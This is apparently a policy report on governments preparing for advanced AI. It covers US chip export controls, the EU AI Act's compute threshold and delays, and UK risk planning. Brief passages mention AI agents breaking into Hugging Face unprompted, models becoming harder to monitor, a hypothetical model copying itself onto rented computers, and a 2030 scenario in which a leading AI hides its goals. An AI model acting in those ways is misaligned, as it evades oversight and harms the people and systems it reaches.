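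Developers choose whether to give the government early access to their models, and the auditors under the Accord report to company boards. The Force's leaders come mostly from law, investment and business, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton has an engineering degree but spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and financial regulator. Before joining the government, Kupor helped run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

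Kupor seems to accept part of the criticism. He told CNBC, "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," and said the Force was considering how the government could verify their safety claims itself. Federal agencies already do some testing of models, as Kratsios mentioned at the United Nations.

Any government would rely on AI companies for some of its knowledge, because they have the models, the records and many of the best specialists. This matters most if the companies can refuse to share what they know. Clayton has cited finance as an example, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked with the industry to develop ways to measure risk, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. But bank examiners can demand a bank's records, whereas Clayton will have to ask AI companies for information unless Congress passes a reporting law or the administration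 finds the power in an existing one.

This dependence makes it harder to plan for an unknown date, because the companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate some of their internal evidence and hide the rest. DARPA's director could visit the Fifth Generation project and judge it for himself, but Clayton's group has no comparable right to visit an American laboratory.

### What survives an election

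A president can cancel an earlier president's executive order with a signature, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order when he took office in 2025. A new president could end the Super Intelligence order and the Force just as quickly after January 2029, and the companies can abandon the Accord whenever they like. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

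The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave the Democrats both houses of Congress from January but left Trump in office. Within days of the vote, Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reported that they had won at least 252 of the 435 House seats and would hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, with 25 House races and two Senate races undecided. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes. Even if the Democrats won every undecided race, they would need Republican votes to repeal Trump's orders over his veto.

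They can hold hearings and demand documents, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the technology companies' dealings with the administration. The reports of the Pentagon's committee and Clayton's group are due within weeks of the new Congress convening, so Congress will have an early chance to question both bodies. It can also attach AI measures to the annual defence act, as it did with Section 1535. Presidents are reluctant to veto the act because it authorises military programmes and pay.

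A new president cannot cancel section 1535 by signature, but it is set to expire before the next presidential election. A closing date is useful because it forces Congress to decide whether a committee is worth keeping, but this date is very early for a body meant to prepare for AGI. If AGI arrived in October 2032, as Metaculus forecasts, the committee would have been gone for nearly five years, unless Congress extends it.

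## American chip export controls and the length of a lead

The new American bodies mostly study and advise, but the United States also has a binding policy meant to keep it ahead. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This immediately reduces the compute available to Chinese developers, but it also gives China a reason to build a chip industry that doesn't need American suppliers. The value of the restrictions depends largely on whether powerful AI arrives before that industry is ready.

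### The limits and the chips designed to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced ones, and it normally refused to grant them. BIS argued that China could use the chips to develop weapons and speed up military planning. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said it now needed "as large of a lead as possible", but didn't say by when the lead had to produce results.

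The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just over the limit. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

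Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed down the newer H100 in a similar way and sold it as the H800. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model it built R1 on.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit, which brought both chips under the rules, and added a limit on processing power per unit of chip area. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters also had to notify BIS before selling some chips just below the limits. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a score of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. But the H20 had fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. The chip became more valuable once developers released reasoning models, which use a lot of compute to answer each question.

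### Reversals

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, named for the spread of American technology abroad. It would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but let close allies buy freely and limited how much compute most other countries could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally replace it until November 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.

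Donald Trump also changed direction on individual chips. His administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow it again in July. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In December he approved the H200, which has better memory than the H100 and the same processing power, more than six times that of the H20.

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications to export certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule covered chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers.

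By the end of May, BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Beijing restricted H200 imports to help Chinese chipmakers, and that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

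Chinese companies were renting chips they couldn't buy. The 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but left unclear whether this covered renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet this demand.

On 16 November 2026, BIS restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent compute abroad, amid a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities were investigating for diverting chips to China. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. Data centres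 that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American buyers.

The rule does not apply to computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as choosing the next video in an app. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, both recommends videos and develops advanced models, so BIS will have to find out what the company uses its rented chips for.

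### Why the arrival date matters

The controls leave China short of compute until its own factories can replace the chips it would have bought. If they can do so by the end of 2030, the illustrative probabilities used earlier give a 35% chance that AGI arrives during the shortage. In the other 65% of cases, AGI arrives after the controls have stopped holding China back, or never arrives.

| China can replace American chips | Chance that AGI arrives first |
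|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 15% |
| End of 2030 | 35% |
| End of 2032 | 50% |

Only part of the 65% counts against the controls, because China was trying to make its own chips before 2022 and would have continued anyway. Suppose that without the controls it would have succeeded at the end of 2032, two years later than with them. The controls then help the United States if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 (35%) and hurt it if AGI arrives in the following two years (15%), when China would otherwise still have depended on American suppliers. After 2032 China has its own supply either way. On these figures the controls are worthwhile unless the harm in the second case is more than about 2.3 times the benefit in the first.

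That calculation leaves out any lasting damage, such as Chinese chipmakers growing strong enough to take Nvidia's customers in other countries. It also assumes that Washington could use China's dependence at the crucial moment. A chip sold in 2026 will still work in 2029, so a later ban would leave China with the chips it had already bought. The United States can cut off access to rented chips much faster, which is an argument for renting compute to China under supervision instead of selling it hardware.

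If 2028 ends without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next two years is 20/85, or about 24%. A government that justified the controls in 2026 by citing a 35% chance should therefore reassess them in 2028, using what it then knows about Chinese factories.

A ban on selling chips to China creates customers for Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, while a ban on selling chipmaking equipment delays Huawei's ability to supply those customers. The argument that controls help to create a competitor is therefore much stronger against the chip ban than against the equipment ban.

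### China's own chips

Chinese factories are still far from replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. David Feith, who argues for strict controls, wrote for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei's latest chip still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

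Memory is one of the main bottlenecks. China's CXMT has started making HBM3, fast memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has limited capacity and can't produce the most advanced chips, largely because it has trouble getting the necessary machines.

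The same article reports that the bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That seems to point the other way, but their share would also rise if foreign chips disappeared from the market and Chinese companies had to manage with fewer chips overall. In this sense, China could stop needing American chips and still have far less compute than the United States.

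*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. It models two American policies, one that lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers and one that enforces strict controls.

| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
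|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

China does not catch up by 2030 in any of these cases, so that year seems early for the shortage to end if ending it means matching the United States. But national totals may overstate the American lead in building AGI, because several competing companies divide the American chips among themselves. If the Chinese government concentrated its chips in one laboratory, it could narrow a fivefold gap considerably.

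### Smuggled and rented chips

The controls have never kept all restricted chips out of China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's compute.

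These estimates come from models and have very wide ranges, but there is also direct evidence of smuggling. American prosecutors described a case in which an official visited a Southeast Asian warehouse to check on Nvidia-powered servers, and a company showed the official dummies carrying stickers peeled from the real ones. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the company had allegedly sent servers worth at least $510 million to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 1 December 2026 he acknowledged under oath that some chips had reached China, according to lawmakers quoted in Ng's *Five takeaways from Jensen Huang's 11-hour questioning in Washington*.

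Enforcement has been limited. BIS had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, only one of them in Southeast Asia, and planned to have twenty by the end of 2026.

Estimates of how much AI compute China rents also vary. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, puts rented chips at 24% of China's AI compute and smuggled ones at 22%. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, now estimates that about a fifth is rented, down from more than a third in its April estimate. Counting only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models raises the share to a third.

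ChinaTalk calculates that each additional 10% of this rented compute the November rule blocks would put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. BIS would therefore have to block roughly half of it to gain the six months in the title. If that also delayed the end of the Chinese shortage from the end of 2030 to the middle of 2031, the chance that AGI arrives before the shortage ends would rise from 35% to about 39%. The gain is modest, but it would cost American chipmakers little if American companies rented the Malaysian chips instead.

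### The gap between the models

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. After the November rule, Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that the company would train its models more slowly and delay updates. Eddie Wu of Alibaba thinks his company's shortage may worsen over the next two years. Lau and Wu are more believable because they were giving investors bad news, although executives can also blame a shortage for a disappointing product.

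Yet Chinese models have stayed fairly close. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute. Effective training compute grows roughly tenfold a year, so a sixteenfold shortage should put China about 14 months behind. Something is probably offsetting part of the shortage, although total compute is only a rough guide to the size of the largest training runs.

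Efficient engineering and distillation are both likely explanations for the small gap between Chinese and American models. In distillation, a developer repeatedly questions a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, which several leading Chinese laboratories dispute. If the committee is right, the small gap is weaker evidence that China could reach AGI first, because a developer can't distil a model that nobody has built yet. Distillation could still let China follow within months.

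The gap may now be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests it could reach nine months as rented chips become scarcer and American companies make distillation harder. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases. It is too early to attribute much of this to the November rule, because American developers have also released stronger models and most of the affected data centres still have time to apply for licences.

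### What each side assumes about timing

A lead of six to nine months could be decisive or almost worthless. Rhodium Group traces the American dispute over chip controls to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think this may be months away and could give the leader a decisive advantage. They also want the lead because American developers can slow down for safety if China slows down. Anthropic competes with Chinese models and doesn't sell chips to China, so the policy also suits its business.

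Huang expects gradual progress. He told Congress that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). His argument holds only if the contest lasts long enough for China's dependence on American chips to become useful to the United States, and if Beijing accepts that dependence. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 suggest that it won't. Nvidia would earn billions from the sales, but some Chinese analysts agree with Huang about the effect of a ban. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the shift to Chinese chips.

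American officials have relied on both assumptions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in January 2026 that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", a benefit that would take years to build. In June Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial and that America had to sustain its lead, but like Kessler he gave no date for powerful AI.

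Rhodium Group thinks the most likely course is somewhere between the two policies, partly because Washington fears retaliation. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Beijing has warned of countermeasures but on 24 November extended its pause on export limits for gallium and other minerals used in chips.

A compromise between banning and allowing chip sales can be sensible when nobody knows the date dominant AI will arrive, but alternating between the two is harder to defend. Chinese companies learn from every new ban that they can't rely on American chips. A later approval doesn't restore their trust, but it does give them more compute for as long as the chips last.

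## The European Union's AI Act and its shifting deadlines

The United States has changed its chip controls repeatedly since 2022, while the European Union relies on one large law, the AI Act, which is much slower to change. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Before it entered into force in August 2024, legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the proposal had no rules for. Most of the Act's rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in July 2026 legislators postponed many of the rules from the original proposal.

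### From uses to models

The Commission built its proposal around what people use AI for. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and to set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Most other AI would face few new rules or none. Focusing on uses suited a slow legislative process, because unfair hiring does the same harm whichever technology is behind it.

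A language model doesn't fit this scheme well, because its developer doesn't decide what it is for. The same model can tutor a child, screen job applicants or write malicious software. OpenAI launched ChatGPT nineteen months after the proposal, while the European Parliament and the national governments were still working on the text.

| Date | The law | The technology |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model, is ten months old |
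| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | ChatGPT is a week old |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | GPT-4 is three months old |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a deal | Google announces its Gemini models |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | OpenAI releases o1, its first reasoning model, a month later |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
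| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | OpenAI's agents have just attacked another company |

Parliament wanted binding rules for the developers of general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to avoid burdening European developers. Under the final deal, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

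Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen claimed when enforcement began that "Europe anticipated this development". Her claim gives the 2021 proposal too much credit, but it is fairer as a description of the 2023 deal, which covered the most advanced models well before an AI agent broke into a company on its own.

### The compute threshold

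To identify the most advanced models, the Commission presumes under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk) that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would take about a month to do that much computing. In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk.

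A model's training compute is easier to measure in advance than the danger it poses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, points out that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers can also estimate a model's compute before training starts, and outsiders such as the company renting out the chips may be able to check it. Training above the threshold is expensive, so the rule spares universities and small firms. Regulators also don't need to forecast when dangerous models will arrive, because the duties begin whenever a developer crosses the threshold.

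The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the reasoning that developers should know early because they reserve their chips well ahead. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument.

Recent counts of the models above the threshold are poor. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology firm, put the number at "30+" in mid-2026, apparently using a figure from Epoch AI. The real number is probably higher, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Even 30 is more than Erben and colleagues recommend. They think the threshold works best when it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

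### Why the number goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. At the growth rates given earlier, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly 90-fold in the three years since the December 2023 deal, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 27. Developers could therefore match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 4 × 10^23 FLOP today, far below the threshold.

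These trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. The Commission should raise it if the purpose is to catch only the most advanced models, because ordinary models now cross it. But if the Act is meant to catch every model that can help someone build a weapon, the threshold should be lower, because models need less and less compute to gain that ability. The Act leans towards the first purpose. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can therefore fall outside this definition once better models exist, even though a pathogen designed with it would be just as dangerous.

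Training compute has also become a weaker guide to what a model can do. The threshold doesn't count the compute that reasoning models such as o1 use to answer each question. Developers now use existing models to generate training data, and they update their models so often that it is hard to say when one becomes a new model. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before release. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends it only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely.

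The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure adopted under powers granted by an existing law, and must do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this period to six. The change takes effect if neither objects. At recent rates, the largest training runs only about double in six months, so a delay of that length is tolerable. In July 2026, the threshold in the official text was still 10^25.

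The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can consider how many users the model has, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. This closes much of the gap left by the threshold, if officials notice the model in time.

### The Omnibus delay

The rules for high-risk uses had a different problem. European standards bodies had not finished the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to rely on, and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were not ready either. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which became part of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act.

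| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Careful companies had therefore spent months preparing for a date that no longer applied.

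The case for the delay is practical. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what that meant and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared. The rules would also have protected few people while no authority was ready to check compliance. Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45.

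The delay means that someone rejected by a faulty recruitment program in early 2027 will have to rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws. It also lets more systems avoid the rules after they begin, because most high-risk systems already on sale by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. If a company sells one copy of a system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

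Waiting doesn't guarantee better standards either. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling at the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimates, it would grow about fourteenfold in sixteen months. Standards written for programs that score job applications may be of little use for an agent that runs the whole recruitment process.

The Commission had first proposed starting the rules a set time after the standards were ready, and no later than the two new dates. Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission's version dealt better with an unknown lead time, since the rules could have started early if the standards were ready early. But it would have made planning harder for companies and given anyone who wanted later rules a reason to slow the standards down.

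By the spring of 2026 some delay was probably unavoidable, but it was still a failure of planning, because legislators had set a deadline without making sure the preparatory work could be finished in time. Companies may now reasonably wonder whether the new dates will hold. The delay matters less for AGI preparation than headlines about a postponed AI Act suggest, because the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

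### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order changes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

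The EU gained these enforcement powers about three weeks after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. In Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI argues that the first three to six months of enforcement will probably set the tone for years. She wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

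The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

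By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Jay Clayton's group in Washington has no known legal power to demand such answers.

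The Act's weak point is checking whether companies comply. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, roughly one for each model if about 30 are above the threshold. The 60 scientists on the Commission's panel can help, but in an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups warn that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

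The Commission is also under pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most of the companies with the largest models are American, so any serious fine under the AI Act could lead to a trade dispute.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

At the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year", according to the text of the speech republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The Act itself sets no date for human-level AI.

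She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had committed 90% of its current budget in advance, based on plans from 2019 and 2020, and she said nobody knew what the EU would face next.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a freedom of information request for the evidence behind the remark. The Commission eventually supplied its sources, which included statements by Jensen Huang of Nvidia (The National, 2025). Huang has an obvious interest in high expectations for AI.

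On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the remark. They complained that it relied on marketing by technology executives and that such hype could lead to harmful policy, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They also asked the Commission to examine companies' claims carefully and seek impartial evidence. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reports that more than 200 people had signed the request a week later.

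The scientists were right about the evidence. The Commission could have cited the AI Impacts surveys or Metaculus, where forecasters were predicting AGI in mid-2030 a few months before the speech, but neither supported 2026 as a central estimate for AGI. Von der Leyen, however, spoke only of AI that would "approach" human reasoning, a claim too vague to prove right or wrong.

Her case for a flexible budget didn't depend on the date. Not knowing whether AI might approach human reasoning in 2026 or in 2050 is a good reason not to commit 90% of the money years ahead. She made a sound argument easier to dismiss by naming a single year on the word of people with a commercial interest in the prediction.

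### What can change without a new law

The AI Act has some of the flexibility that von der Leyen wanted for the budget, but only in certain parts.

| Part of the Act | How it can change |
|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Delegated act |
| Criteria for designating risky models | Delegated act |
| Documents that model developers must keep | Delegated act |
| List of high-risk uses | Delegated act, within the areas the Act already covers |
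| Advice on what the rules mean | Commission guidelines |
| Banned practices | New law |
| Starting dates and maximum fines | New law |

Guidelines are the quickest to change because Parliament and the national governments don't vote on them, but they can only explain the law, not override it. On 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties for general-purpose models began, the Commission adopted guidelines on which of these models the Act covers, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code for general-purpose models, but Meta has not.

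The rules for general-purpose models are the easiest to adapt, probably because legislators wrote them after ChatGPT had shown how quickly the technology could change. The bans are among the hardest, for good reason. A ban restricts what people and companies may do, so elected representatives should decide on it, but a new kind of harm can spread while they deliberate.

This happened with AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. In January 2026 the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to begin investigating such images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Legislators added a ban on these systems to the AI Act through the Omnibus, and it applied from 2 December. Eleven months is fast for EU legislation, and was possible largely because a bill to amend the Act was already under way.

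## Britain: scenario planning and a two-year risk horizon

The EU put most of its preparation for advanced AI into one law. Britain has no comparable law and relies more on planning inside government, using several methods that treat time differently. Officials rank emergencies by how likely they are in the next few years. They also use scenarios set in 2030 that differ in what AI can do by then. A government institute tests today's models. In August 2026 a group of researchers proposed another method, which avoids forecasts by asking what the government would need to be able to do in a crisis.

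### Ranking emergencies

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the government's classified assessment of the emergencies Britain could face, and the National Risk Register is its public version. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a 5 means a chance above 25%. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including to people, the economy and essential services. The 2026 register has 87 risks.

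In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach is badly suited to advanced AI. They report that the NSRA excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. Government documents only partly confirm these exclusions.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released a Cabinet Office guide, apparently to the 2019 edition, that contains both limits. Officials could include a risk only if it could credibly occur within two years. That generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. An attack could qualify instead if there was credible evidence that somebody intended and was able to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable.

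The two-year limit no longer applies to every risk. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains that, since the 2023 edition, officials have assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years and deliberate attacks over two. The 2026 guide gives the same periods. It is unclear whether the likelihood floor still applies. The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2* describes an earlier NSRA that covered 20 years.

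AI doesn't fit neatly into either period. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen is clearly a malicious threat, so the two-year period applies. But nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and it's hard to say whether a similar attack on a British hospital would count as malicious or accidental.

The choice of period affects the likelihood score. On the illustrative probabilities used earlier, the chance that AGI exists is 15% by the end of 2028 and a little over 40% by the end of 2031. The arrival of AGI would therefore score 4 over two years and 5 over five years.

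Still, the two limits probably matter less than Mengesha and colleagues suggest. A 15% chance within two years easily passes both, and so would a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% a year. A lack of evidence is a bigger obstacle. In its older guide, the Cabinet Office told officials to set aside risks they didn't have enough evidence to assess, and evidence is often lacking for a danger that has never occurred.

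The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. Officials must consider how AI could worsen the emergencies on the register, for example by making cyberattacks faster. Mengesha and colleagues object that this approach leaves out sudden crises that AI itself causes.

### Preparing for influenza and meeting Covid

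Pandemic influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020. Britain had correctly identified a pandemic as one of its greatest dangers, but it had planned mainly for influenza rather than a coronavirus. The leaked 2019 assessment estimated that even a moderate pandemic could kill more than 65,000 people, the New Statesman (2020) reported. It rated a coronavirus outbreak as potentially less damaging than influenza.

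In a January 2023 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning, said the official advice had been to expect up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus pandemic. About 211,000 people had died by then.

The Cabinet Office had reasoned that any new airborne disease would resemble influenza closely enough for the plans to overlap, and to some extent they did. The 2019 assessment urged ministers to stockpile protective equipment and plan for contact tracing, both of which were useful against Covid. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the planners failed to anticipate spread by people without symptoms. Asking sick people to stay at home does little to prevent such spread.

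Officials knew about some of the method's weaknesses before Covid. In *2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA)*, a Cabinet Office letter from July 2019, Hammond (2019) agreed with the government's scientific advisers that how to define worst-case scenarios and how to assess risks that affect one another should be priorities. The Cabinet Office later replaced the influenza scenario with a more general one. The 2026 register puts the chance of a pandemic from an unknown "disease X" at 5% to 25% and assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms.

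A similar mistake with AI would be to prepare for a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen and then face a model that copies itself onto rented computers. A clear chain of command would help in both cases, but a stock of vaccines would help only against the pathogen. The government partly allows for this by planning for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. Those plans help with the damage, but stopping the model would take other powers and skills.

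### Five versions of 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. The paper sets out five possible futures without estimating how likely any of them is.

| World | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little economic growth from AI, few job losses, and defences contain most attacks |
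| Open Frontier | Same as in Slow Burn | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People still supervise most work, the economy booms and allies agree safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Same as in Augmented Growth | Two American companies dominate, many office workers lose their jobs and most profits go abroad |
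| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The United States and China race, and the leading AI hides its own goals while running critical systems |

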